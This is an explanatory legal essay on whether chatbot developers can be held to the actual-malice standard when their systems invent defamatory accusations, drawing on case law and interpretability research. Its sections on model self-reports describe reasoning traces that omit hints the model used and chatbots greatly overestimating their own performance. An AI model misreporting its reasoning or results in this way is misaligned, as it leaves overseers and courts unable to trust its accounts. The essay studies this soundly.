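# Actual malice and AI speakers: proving fault when an AI system writes the defamatory statement

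## What is actual malice, and why is it hard to apply to AI text?

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States it is mostly state law, but since 1964 the Supreme Court has read the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, as limiting it. The best known of these limits is the actual malice rule, which requires a politician, celebrity or other public figure who sues to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or published it with reckless disregard for whether it was. Despite its name, the rule concerns the speaker's attitude toward the truth, not ill will toward the person. A columnist who invents a quotation from a senator has acted with actual malice even if she bears him no grudge. If she loathes him but believes every word of a mistaken attack, she has not.

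Judges developed the actual malice rule in cases about newspapers, a press conference and a campaign broadcast, where a person had chosen the words. Chatbots now write statements about real people too. In 2023, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, a journalist asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant who had embezzled the foundation's money, though nobody had accused him of anything like that. Walters sued OpenAI, and what OpenAI could have known about that sentence became an issue in the case.

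### Elements and levels of fault

*Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client memorandum from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four things a defamation plaintiff must prove: the defendant published a statement to a third person, the statement was a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, the defendant was at fault to the degree the law requires, and the statement harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

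Some elements of defamation are easy to prove when a chatbot wrote the statement. Publication requires only one reader, so an answer in a private chat can qualify if the law treats the company as the speaker. Falsity is rarely disputed because the typical case involves a made-up crime or lawsuit. Meaning can be harder to prove, because a statement isn't defamatory if no reasonable reader would take it as fact, and chatbots come with warnings about mistakes. The largest obstacle, in Quinn Emanuel's view, is fault, which has three levels.

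| Level of fault | What the plaintiff must prove about the defendant | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing beyond the publication itself; honest belief and careful checking are no defence | Alabama libel law before 1964; the Supreme Court has since barred it, at least for statements on matters of public concern |
| Negligence | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken | The usual minimum for private figures |
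| Actual malice | The defendant knew the statement was false, or had serious doubts and published anyway | Public officials and public figures; often also private figures who want presumed or punitive damages |

Actual malice differs in kind from negligence. A jury decides whether an editor was negligent by comparing them with a hypothetical careful editor, but to find actual malice it must determine what the editor actually thought.

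### Where the rule comes from

The actual malice standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). On March 29, 1960, the Times ran a full-page advertisement, "Heed Their Rising Voices", which appealed for money for the civil rights movement and for the legal defence of Martin Luther King Jr. It got several facts wrong about events in Montgomery, Alabama. Police had gone to a college campus in large numbers but had not ringed it, nobody had padlocked the dining hall, and officers had arrested King four times, not seven. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the Montgomery police, sued, although the text did not name him and only about 35 copies of the paper had reached Montgomery County. The trial judge told the jury to presume both falsity and malice, and under Alabama law a defendant could avoid liability only by proving the words true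 in all their particulars. The jury awarded Sullivan the full $500,000 he had asked for, against the newspaper and four Black clergymen whose names appeared under the appeal.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Brennan wrote that "erroneous statement is inevitable in free debate", and that if critics of officials must guarantee every fact, they will also hold back true criticism, because they doubt they can prove it in court or fear the expense of trying. That fear was reasonable given the sums involved. Sullivan had made no effort to prove any financial loss, yet his award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute. Another plaintiff had already won $500,000 over the same advertisement, and three more suits sought a total of $2 million.

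Brennan also drew on an earlier case about a bookseller. The Court had refused to let a state convict a man for stocking an obscene book whose contents he did not know, because a seller under that threat would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would have fewer books. This is the part of *Sullivan* most relevant to chatbots, because a developer, meaning the company that builds an AI model and offers it to the public, could not run a chatbot at all if its staff had to read each answer first. But Brennan was defending a privilege for what he called the "citizen-critic of government", and inventing an embezzlement charge against a radio host is rather different from criticizing the government.

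A public official cannot recover damages for a defamatory falsehood about official conduct without proving that the defendant made the statement knowing it was false or "with reckless disregard of whether it was false or not". The Court later extended this rule to public figures. Applying it to the Times, the justices found negligence at most. Staff had not checked the advertisement against the paper's own news stories, which would have exposed the errors, but having those stories on file did not prove that the Times knew the advertisement was false. Sullivan had to prove that the people responsible for publishing it had the required state of mind, and they had trusted its well-known sponsors.

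Supreme Court Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have urged the Court to revisit the actual malice rule. In March 2026, Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated an older complaint that it has "no relation to the text, history, or structure of the Constitution". Every American court must still apply the rule.

### What "reckless disregard" came to mean

*Sullivan* left "reckless" undefined, and in ordinary speech the word covers a good deal of plain carelessness. Three later decisions narrowed it.

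The U.S. Supreme Court's *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964) separated actual malice from hatred. Jim Garrison, the district attorney in New Orleans, had called a press conference to accuse eight local judges of laziness and to hint at "racketeer influences" on them. A Louisiana court convicted him of criminal defamation under a statute that allowed punishment for statements made out of ill will. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that even a speaker who hates his target adds something to public debate if he honestly believes what he says. It held that the state could punish only false statements made with knowledge that they were false or with a "high degree of awareness" that they were probably false. A developer therefore gains nothing by pointing out that its chatbot bears no ill will.

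Four years later, in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the plaintiff needs evidence that the speaker "in fact entertained serious doubts" about whether the statement was true, in the sentence that courts now quote most. In 1962 Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read out on television the sworn answers of a union member named J. D. Albin, which falsely implied that a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, had taken money from a union boss. St. Amant had no personal knowledge of the matter and had checked nothing with the union office. Louisiana's highest court thought that was reckless, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the test does not depend on what a prudent publisher would have done.

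Justice Byron White, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that such a test "puts a premium on ignorance", since a publisher who asks no questions will have no doubts. He replied that the public's stake in discussing officials is great enough to justify this drawback, and that defendants cannot win merely by swearing that they believed the story. A jury may disbelieve them if they made the story up, if it rests wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call, if it is so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it, or if they had obvious reasons to doubt their informant. Justice Abe Fortas, dissenting, would have required St. Amant to make a good-faith check before accusing a man of a crime.

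The U.S. Supreme Court's *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989) reduced the advantage a publisher gains by not checking a story. Daniel Connaughton, a candidate for judge in Hamilton, Ohio, sued a local newspaper that had backed his opponent. The paper had quoted a grand jury witness, Alice Thompson, who said that Connaughton had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida for their help. Its editor had staff interview every witness to the conversation except the sister, Patsy Stephens, the one person who Thompson said could confirm the story. The other witnesses all denied it. The justices unanimously upheld a verdict of $5,000 in compensatory damages and $195,000 in punitive damages. Failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, but deliberately avoiding the truth can, because a publisher who does so probably suspects the story is false.

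A California appeal court applied the same idea in *Collins v. Waters*. It held that a jury could infer "willful blindness" from Waters's failure to take an easy and conclusive step to check Collins's discharge status, when Collins had facially valid proof that Waters's statement was wrong. A plaintiff can therefore point to how easy the check was and how strongly the evidence suggested it was needed.

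### Proving what someone thought

The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above the one in ordinary civil cases, where it is enough to show that something is more likely true than not. One California court asked for evidence that commands "the unhesitating assent of every reasonable mind", a phrase quoted in *Actual Malice Practice Guide* (Kimrey, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a handbook for lawyers who defend the press. Two other rules in the handbook matter for machine-written text. Courts consider the defendant's state of mind at the time of publication, so information that arrives later does not establish malice. The plaintiff must also prove knowledge of falsity for each statement separately.

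Defendants rarely admit to doubts, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Besides the examples in *St. Amant* and *Harte-Hanks*, they have considered how a story was put together. The classic case is Fact magazine's article on Senator Barry Goldwater. Its writers settled beforehand on a thesis about his insecurity, ignored whatever was favourable to him and ran a sham poll of psychiatrists, and a federal appeals court upheld the jury's verdict against them. Another court found enough evidence where a magazine deliberately ignored facts that cleared the plaintiff. A defendant's own earlier reporting is also strong evidence if it contradicts the defamatory statement.

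According to Kimrey and colleagues, bias, ill will, a single source, a hostile source and the plaintiff's own denial all fail to establish actual malice. Theirs is a defence handbook, so this emphasis is expected, and they mention that plaintiffs' lawyers have a rival list of 24 "badges" of malice. Neither side disputes that the evidence must bear on what the defendant actually believed.

A recent decision shows how firmly judges hold to this. Alan Dershowitz, the Harvard law professor, sued CNN over its account of a speech he gave at President Trump's first impeachment trial. In August 2025, the Eleventh Circuit upheld judgment for the network in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.* Dershowitz had internal emails, including one in which a correspondent told CNN's president that Dershowitz had "gone crazy". The judges read the emails as signs of sincerity, "however misplaced". All the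 commentators had testified that they believed what they said. Dershowitz called the testimony scripted and self-serving. The court replied that it probably was, but that he had no evidence to contradict it.

### The stages of a lawsuit

A plaintiff faces this test up to three times. The first can come on a motion to dismiss, before either side has produced evidence, when the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they plausibly show actual malice. Project Veritas, an investigative group, got past this stage in its suit against CNN. The network's anchors had reported that Twitter suspended the group for misinformation, but four days earlier CNN's website had given the real reason, an alleged posting of private information, and one of the same anchors had already reported it. The anchor's earlier report explains why the group succeeded where Sullivan, who relied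 on the Times's files, did not.

Discovery comes next, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, and the judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Dershowitz and Walters both lost at this stage. The Georgia judge in Walters's case had denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss without explanation, but she granted summary judgment on May 19, 2025. Haynes Boone reports that Walters had offered no testimony, document or expert report to show even that OpenAI was negligent.

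Discovery is likely to decide many AI cases because the company holds the evidence. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson expect courts to order disclosure of logs showing where training data came from, what filters were in place and how staff handled complaints.

If the case reaches trial, the plaintiff must persuade the jury to the same high standard, and an appeals court can still overturn a verdict in the plaintiff's favor. Appeal judges examine the whole record for themselves, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Sullivan*. They have also held that a jury's refusal to believe a defendant's denial is not, on its own, clear and convincing proof of the opposite.

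### How a language model comes to invent an accusation

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model gives high probability to the words that come next. To answer a question, the model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This process does not include looking up a record on the person the question is about. A developer can connect a search tool that adds web pages to the model's input, but the model still composes its summary of them one word at a time.

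When a model lacks reliable information, it keeps generating text and fills the gap with whatever fits the pattern. Engineers call the result a hallucination. In the Walters case, ChatGPT could not open the document the journalist had linked, and its output included a warning about this. But summaries of legal complaints typically include a plaintiff, a defendant and some misconduct, and in a dispute around a foundation, a likely kind of misconduct is theft of its money. A model can fill in each of these plausibly without any source for the whole. It can also combine true facts incorrectly. Quinn Emanuel describes a summary by Microsoft's search engine Bing that merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, using the single word "however". No person wrote that sentence, and no editor would have read it before the user did.

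This way of producing text also makes it uncertain whether AI developers can use a defence that internet companies usually rely on. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content "provided by another information content provider", so a social network is generally not liable for a user's libel. Funk and Anderson argue that Section 230 may not cover a chatbot's answer, because courts distinguish between hosting other people's words and contributing materially to their creation. A developer would reply that the model only rearranges what others have written. Quinn Emanuel still called the question unsettled in February 2026, and the judge in the Walters case ruled for OpenAI on other grounds.

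### Who the defendant might be

Haynes Boone imagines a reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player and prints the answer, which includes a drunk-driving arrest that belongs to another player of the same name. The player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. The reporter is first a user of the system and then a republisher, someone who passes on a statement that another person or an AI system made. Actual malice works normally here because a person read the sentence before printing it, and the saved prompts and answers may show exactly what warnings that person saw. Quinn Emanuel accordingly expects fault to be easier to prove against republishers.

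An operator, the person or firm that sets up an AI agent, is further removed from the text. An agent is a system that acts on its own over many steps, for example by posting to websites through its own accounts. The operator chooses the agent's instructions and keeps it running, but may not see a particular post until someone complains about it.

The developer is usually the richest defendant and the one whose state of mind is hardest to connect to the defamatory statement. In one of the examples in *St. Amant*, a reporter fabricates a story, which proves knowledge because he knows he made it up. A hallucination is also a fabrication, but no employee of the developer made it up. The newspaper in *Harte-Hanks* avoided a particular witness to a particular conversation, whereas a developer's staff cannot avoid checking a claim that they do not know exists. The timing does not fit either, because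 a chatbot writes its answer and delivers it to the reader in the same few seconds.

A plaintiff could avoid these problems if the model itself had the knowledge. Quinn Emanuel finds it implausible that a "probabilistic language model" knows whether its next word is true, let alone has serious doubts about it. Funk and Anderson write that algorithms cannot form the necessary intent. Each article makes the point in about a sentence, with little argument.

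## Can an AI system itself know that a statement is false?

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, has argued at length about whether a machine can have knowledge, a question some lawyers dismiss in a sentence. He gave a public lecture on the subject in October 2023 at the University of Minnesota (2023), which announced that he would end by asking why computers can't be liable for defamation if corporations can be human enough to be. The written version, *The Defamation Machine* (Grimmelmann, 2024), starts with the question "Can ChatGPT commit libel?" and identifies two underlying problems, whether an AI system can produce meaning and whether it can have knowledge.

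Meaning and knowledge belong to different elements of a libel claim. A sentence without meaning cannot be a statement of fact, and actual malice requires knowledge or something close to it. If a neighbour teaches a parrot to shriek "the mayor takes bribes", passers-by understand the words, though the parrot knows nothing about the mayor. If a chatbot's sentence means nothing, it contains no claim for the system to doubt, and the suit fails before the court considers fault. Even if the sentence does mean something, it is still an open question whether the system knew it was false.

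Grimmelmann uses two thought experiments to work through the problems. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a questioner exchanging typed messages with it could not tell it from a person. John Searle replied in 1980 with the Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching symbols and passes out answers that seem fluent to the people outside. The experiments fit the two elements of libel fairly well. A court decides what a statement means by considering how a reasonable reader would take it, which is close to Turing's test. Actual malice concerns the speaker's state of mind, which is closer to Searle's question of whether the man in the room understands what he writes.

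Lawyers need not accept philosophers' conclusions on this question. Grimmelmann writes that the legal system has always indulged in "a healthy artificiality about artificial persons". A corporation has no brain and no beliefs, yet courts find that corporations lied, and juries award damages against them. If courts can use this fiction for a newspaper company, they are free to use it for a computer, even if ChatGPT understands nothing.

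The comparison between an AI system and a corporation is weak because, as Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) point out in *Intentionally Unintentional*, a corporation is made up of humans and a language model is not. When a court finds that a newspaper company knew a story was false, it attributes an editor's knowledge to the company, which is why the Times's files alone did not count as knowledge in *Sullivan*. A model has no editor whose knowledge could be attributed to it, so unless it has some state of its own that deserves to be called knowledge, a court that says it knew a statement was false is inventing that knowledge.

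### Burk's case that the output means nothing

Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, would end Grimmelmann's analysis at the first problem. In *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker* (2024), he argues that language models cannot match what they write to the real world and do not try to. In semiotics, the study of signs, "asemic" writing looks like writing but has no content of its own. Burk calls chatbot text a nearly perfect case of it, made of "symbols that have no meaning except for meaning imputed to them by a reader". Libel requires a speaker who says something, and on Burk's view nobody has said anything when a chatbot produces text. In his course notes, *AI and Defamation*, Grimmelmann calls this the "most pungent" argument that AI output is not meaningful enough to defame.

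Atkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from free speech law. They note that the Supreme Court protected a black armband that a student wore to protest the Vietnam War, but nobody thinks the First Amendment protects scraps of black cloth on a garment factory's floor, because only the armband was meant to express something. They hold that models have no intention, no theory of other minds and no notion of truth, so in a sense everything a model produces is a hallucination, though much of it happens to match reality.

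Their argument is awkward for AI companies because actual malice is itself a First Amendment protection. If a chatbot's output is not speech, a developer has a much weaker claim to the rule that makes public figures prove knowledge or recklessness, and a legislature could regulate the output as it regulates other products. Atkinson and colleagues welcome that result. A developer that wants both Burk's defence and *Sullivan*'s protection would have to argue that the sentence about the plaintiff is both meaningless and constitutionally protected expression.

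Binns and Edwards (2024) discuss the same inconsistency in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*. American courts have given search results some First Amendment protection even though an algorithm produces them, and Binns and Edwards say it is hard to treat automated output as valuable speech and then deny that it can damage a reputation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in 2013, in a case where Google's autocomplete had added the word "Scientology" to a businessman's name. The court held that a reader could take the suggestion to state a real connection, although no person had composed it.

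A more basic difficulty for Burk is that defamation law has long judged a statement's meaning by how readers understand it. If a printer accidentally swaps two photographs and a schoolteacher's face appears above the word "murderer", the page defames her even though the printer intended no message about her. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on this history in citing the law professor Eugene Volokh's view that a model's output can support a libel claim, much as human error in designing or running a machine has done. Burk concedes that readers supply a meaning, which may be all a plaintiff needs for this element of the tort. *Against Theory, now with bots!*, an essay in literary theory, argues against letting readers supply the meaning. It criticises Ronald Collins and David Skover's defence of free speech rights for algorithms, which took from 1970s literary criticism the idea of speech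 with no intention behind it.

American judges have not settled the matter. *The Listener's First Amendment* recounts that a federal judge in a suit against the companion service Character.AI was "not prepared to hold" that chatbot output is speech, and that she let claims about defective design go forward. That case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. The Georgia judge in Walters's case treated ChatGPT's words much as she would have treated a publisher's. She found that the statement carried no defamatory meaning because of how a reader would have understood it after the warnings, but she did not hold that machine-written text has no meaning.

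Burk's premise about capacity is also partly a factual claim, and researchers can test it.

### Signals of truth inside the model

While a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to compute the next word. A probe is a small program that researchers train to detect information in those activations. They run statements they know to be true or false through the model, record the activations and train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

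Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on a model's internal activations to classify statements as true or false. The statements covered cities, animals, chemical elements, companies and similar subjects. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, so that it could not succeed by memorising the topic. Half the statements were false, so guessing would score 50%, and the probes averaged between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) added simple negations to the statements, and probes that had worked on the originals largely failed. Those probes may have learned which sentences resemble things people write, which is only loosely related to truth.

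Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a stronger test in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They found a direction in the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models that separated true statements from false ones, then changed the activations along that direction while the model was running. This made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The signal therefore affects the model's own processing, which a correlation alone would not show. In legal terms, it is closer to a correct clipping that somebody at the Times was reading than to one that was only in the paper's files.

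*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) reports the result closest to *knowing* falsehood. The researchers asked models the same question many times and used a probe of the models' activations to pick the best answer. Sometimes a model consistently gave a wrong answer even though its activations contained enough information to identify the right one. That resembles a speaker who has the truth available and says something else. But error detectors trained on one kind of question transferred poorly to others, so the researchers doubted that there is one general truth signal. A plaintiff's expert would therefore need a probe validated on accusations about people, not just on trivia questions.

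All these experiments used facts from the model's training text. But when a model invents an accusation, such as embezzlement by a radio host, that text usually contains nothing about whether the accusation is true. In that case, a court would look for a sign that the model lacked the information.

### Signals of ignorance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what determines whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They found features, meaning patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, that push the model toward declining. These features are active by default, but a familiar name activates others that switch them off. The model therefore said which sport Michael Jordan plays but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they artificially activated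 the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

The same mechanism can fail without any tampering. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI scientist, it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model did not have the particular fact. This finding is troubling for public figures, whose names are familiar by definition. It also fits actual malice poorly, because the mechanism that would have served as doubt was suppressed, leaving the model no doubt to disregard. The model is more like St. Amant, who read the accusation on television without checking it or wondering whether it was true.

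Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar recognition signals in Google's Gemma models for athletes, films, cities and songs. Strengthening or weakening these signals could make a model refuse questions about people it recognized or invent details about people it did not.

A later probe comes closer to what a libel plaintiff would want. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Oscar Obeso, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers, and used a second AI system with web search to mark every name, date and citation as supported or invented. They then trained probes to flag the invented ones word by word as the model wrote. On a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the probe gave a randomly chosen invented item a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine one 90% of the time, where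 chance would be 50%. A rival method, which asks the model the same question repeatedly and measures how much the answers disagree, did so 71% of the time.

The timing of the probe's warning matters because courts look at the defendant's state of mind at publication, and the warning exists as the words are generated. But the probe targets invented entities, and many libels falsely connect real ones. Mark Walters and the Second Amendment Foundation both exist. The false part was the relation between them, which a detector for made-up names has not been trained to catch.

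### What models report about themselves

The research gives little reason to trust a chatbot's own account of whether it knew a statement was false. A plaintiff may ask for one anyway, because extracting an internal signal takes specialist work. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google relies partly on an "admission" of this kind.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned this explanation from human text about addition.

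Newer models do somewhat better in a narrow setting. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey recorded the activity pattern for a concept, inserted it into a model's processing during a conversation about something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been inserted. In a second experiment, which bears on intent, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's output and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and offered a reason. The model was apparently consulting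 some trace of its earlier activity, and altering that trace could mislead it about what it had meant to say.

Reports of confidence can be much less accurate. Trent Cash and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, had people and chatbots predict their own scores on several tasks and then estimate them afterwards. Google's Gemini correctly identified, on average, fewer than one of twenty hand-drawn sketches, but afterwards estimated that it had identified about fourteen.

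Many models now also write out reasoning before they answer, and this text resembles the internal emails that libel lawyers look for in discovery. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The absence of any doubt in the reasoning therefore proves little. Reasoning that includes "I can't find a source for this conviction", followed by an answer stating flatly that the person was convicted, is better evidence, because it was written before publication and concerns the sentence at issue. An apology in a new chat the next day is weaker evidence, because the model has no record of the earlier computation and may simply be agreeing with the user who accuses it.

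### A doubtful accusation, stated anyway

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a senator, and it writes, "In 2019 she pleaded guilty to tax fraud." The statement is false. Later, a researcher reruns the conversation with a probe on the model's activations and finds a strong sign of falsehood at the word "guilty". Did the system recklessly disregard the truth?

A plaintiff would start from the phrase "serious doubts". As the model wrote the sentence, a signal inside it tracked that the sentence was unreliable, yet the model did not add even an "allegedly". Volokh, writing at Reason, describes a reporter who phones a man about an accusation, hears that he never pleaded guilty to anything, and prints the accusation anyway. Volokh calls this "textbook" reckless disregard. The plaintiff would argue that the signal was a warning equivalent to the phone call.

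The defence can draw a good reply from the journalist who started the Walters case. He did not believe what ChatGPT told him about the embezzlement, and he checked with Walters directly (Dallas Bar Association, 2026). Doubt leads a person to check, hedge or stay silent. An internal signal that a researcher can extract, but that has no effect on what the model does, is not much like doubt. Disregarding a doubt also implies that one could have heeded it. The plaintiff would need an experiment of the kind Marks and Tegmark ran, showing that the model normally hedges or declines when the signal is stronger, and that something overrode the signal in this case.

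Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 statements are invented, and that the probe flags 80% of the invented ones and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so a flagged statement is invented about 30% of the time. That falls short of the standard in *Garrison*, a high degree of awareness that a statement is probably false. If the probe flags only its strongest signals, it might catch 40% of the invented statements and wrongly flag 0.5% of the sound ones. It would then raise 20 correct warnings and about 5 false ones, and a flagged statement would be invented about 80% of the time. The model and its activations are the same in both cases, so whether the model "doubts" a statement depends on where someone sets the threshold. No court has had to say where a human editor's threshold lies.

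Defenders of machine knowledge can answer that human doubt is also a matter of degree, and that juries routinely infer it from outward signs. If a signal reliably tracked falsity in accusations and usually made the model hedge, it would be strange to say it could never count as doubt just because it occurs in a computer. That argument has some force, and the evidence for it has grown since Burk wrote. On the research so far, though, the senator would probably lose on this point alone. She needs clear and convincing proof, but the probes generalise unevenly, and the link between the signal and the model's behaviour is better established for simple facts than for accusations.

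Letting the plaintiff win on the probe would also discourage developers from studying their models' warnings, since a developer that did so would create evidence against itself, while one that never looked would be safe. Justice White accepted in *St. Amant* that the actual malice test rewards ignorance, but the effect would be worse here because the research that produces the evidence is also the research most likely to prevent the libel.

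If the developer had built the probe into its product, with a rule that blocks any accusation scoring above 95 out of 100, and this one scored 90, the senator could ask what the person who chose that threshold knew about accusations that score 90. She would no longer need to prove that the AI system itself knew the statement was false.

### Why the knowledge must belong to someone who can be sued

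A plaintiff will need a human or a company to sue in any event. Volokh said on a Technology Policy Institute podcast in 2023 that you obviously can't sue the AI, because it is a program. A program has no legal personality, so no court can enter judgment against it, and it has no assets to pay damages. In 1983 a federal appeals court similarly declined to consider whether a city had infringed the free speech rights of Blackie, a cat said to speak English, because Blackie was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights.

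Corporations can be sued because the law made them legal persons, and a legislature could do something similar for AI systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) considers that possibility. It also observes that Volokh's account of chatbot libel has only two possible defendants, the user and the company. For now, then, a finding that a model "knew" a statement was false would matter only as a step toward showing that one of them knew. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid that step by treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions.

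A court would not find it easy to attribute a model's knowledge to the company that runs it. When an employee libels someone, the law can attribute the employee's knowledge to the employer because the employee is a person who had it. To do the same with a model, a court would have to treat the company's own software as a member of staff, and *Sullivan*'s treatment of the Times's files offers little support for that. OpenAI took the opposite position in the Walters case. According to AEI, it argued that there was no evidence "anyone at OpenAI was even aware of the output" before the journalist saw it. OpenAI could have made the same argument even if a probe had found strong signs of doubt in the model.

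## Whose state of mind counts when the defendant is a company?

OpenAI's argument that nobody on its staff knew about the Walters output depends on a rule for organisations that goes back to *Sullivan*. A public figure who sues a company has to prove actual malice in the particular people who were responsible for the publication. Lawyers call this the "bring home" requirement, after a phrase in Justice Brennan's opinion. The requirement works fairly well for newspapers, because a plaintiff can usually find out who wrote and edited a story. Nobody at an AI company writes or edits a chatbot's answer, so the plaintiff has to look to the people who built the system, set its rules or heard complaints about it.

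### From the Times's files to named individuals

The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the Times's own files did not prove actual malice, because that state of mind had to be "brought home to the persons" in the organisation responsible for the advertisement. The justices therefore considered the information available to those people, who had a letter from A. Philip Randolph, whom they knew to be a responsible man, certifying that the sponsors had authorised the use of their names. Their booklet of advertising standards also barred "attacks of a personal character", and they saw none in the text.

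*Dongguk University v. Yale University* (2d Cir. 2013) shows that an organisation can have the truth on file and doubts among its staff and still lack actual malice. In 2005 Dongguk, a South Korean university, hired the art historian Shin Jeong-ah, who had presented a forged certificate of a Yale doctorate. Dongguk sent the certificate to Yale, and an associate dean, Pamela Schirmeister, mistakenly confirmed by fax that it was genuine. When the fraud came out in 2007, Gila Reinstein of Yale's press office told Korean reporters that the fax was a fake and that Yale had never received Dongguk's letter. Both statements were false, and they made it look as if Dongguk had never checked. Yale's deputy general counsel, Susan Carney, had written in emails that the sender's line on the fax troubled her, but she never asked Schirmeister whether she had sent it. After federal prosecutors subpoenaed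 Yale that October, staff found the letter and the fax in a file of old correspondence within a day.

Dongguk lost. The judges wrote that when several people contribute to an organisation's statement, the plaintiff must identify the person responsible for publishing it and prove that this person acted with actual malice. Dongguk had based its case about Reinstein's statements on Carney alone. The judges assumed that she was responsible, read her emails and found that she had repeatedly noted how easily somebody could fake such a line. Her failure to check was at most negligent.

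They left open, in a footnote, whether a plaintiff must also prove by clear and convincing evidence who was responsible. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has required this. The requirement matters little when a story has a byline, but it could decide the case when hundreds of people at a company have worked on a model.

Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, tried to attribute malice to a company instead of looking for it in individuals. He sued Oath, which owned Yahoo News and HuffPost, over eleven articles about reports that he had met Russian officials. He did not allege that the writers of the ten HuffPost articles doubted what they wrote. He argued that Oath and Michael Isikoff, who wrote the Yahoo article that the others drew on, had actual malice, and that a court could impute it to the HuffPost writers. His complaint also mentioned that Oath's former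 chief executive had supported Hillary Clinton.

In *Page v. Oath Inc.* (2022), Page argued that "publisher" in *Sullivan* meant the company. The majority of the Delaware Supreme Court read it to mean the people who took part in drafting the statement. Page therefore had to plead actual malice in the individuals responsible for each article, and only then could Oath be liable as their employer. This was a second ground for the decision, because the court had already found Isikoff's article substantially true. The majority still stated the rule unusually plainly, and it creates a difficulty for anyone suing over a chatbot's answer, which no person drafted.

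### A sentence no employee has read

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, give an example from their own experience. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets. The three researchers suspect that the model connected his name with the subject and then with misappropriation.

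Suppose Lemley sued OpenAI and the court treated him as a public figure. If he were suing a newspaper, his lawyer would ask who wrote and approved the sentence, then question each of them under oath about what they believed when it was published. OpenAI's model generated the sentence in response to a user's question, and the user was the first person to read it. Many people at OpenAI contributed to the system, but none of them had any belief about the sentence when it was published, because they did not know it existed.

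A court could get past part of this problem by treating a chatbot's answer as the company's own act. In copyright cases, judges have held that when software responds automatically to a user's request, the user is the one who acts. Henderson and colleagues nonetheless expect courts to attribute a chatbot's answer to the company, because it chose to design and deploy a system that responds to prompts, even if nobody decides how it will respond to any given one. That reasoning makes the company a publisher, but it doesn't show that anyone there knew or doubted anything about Lemley.

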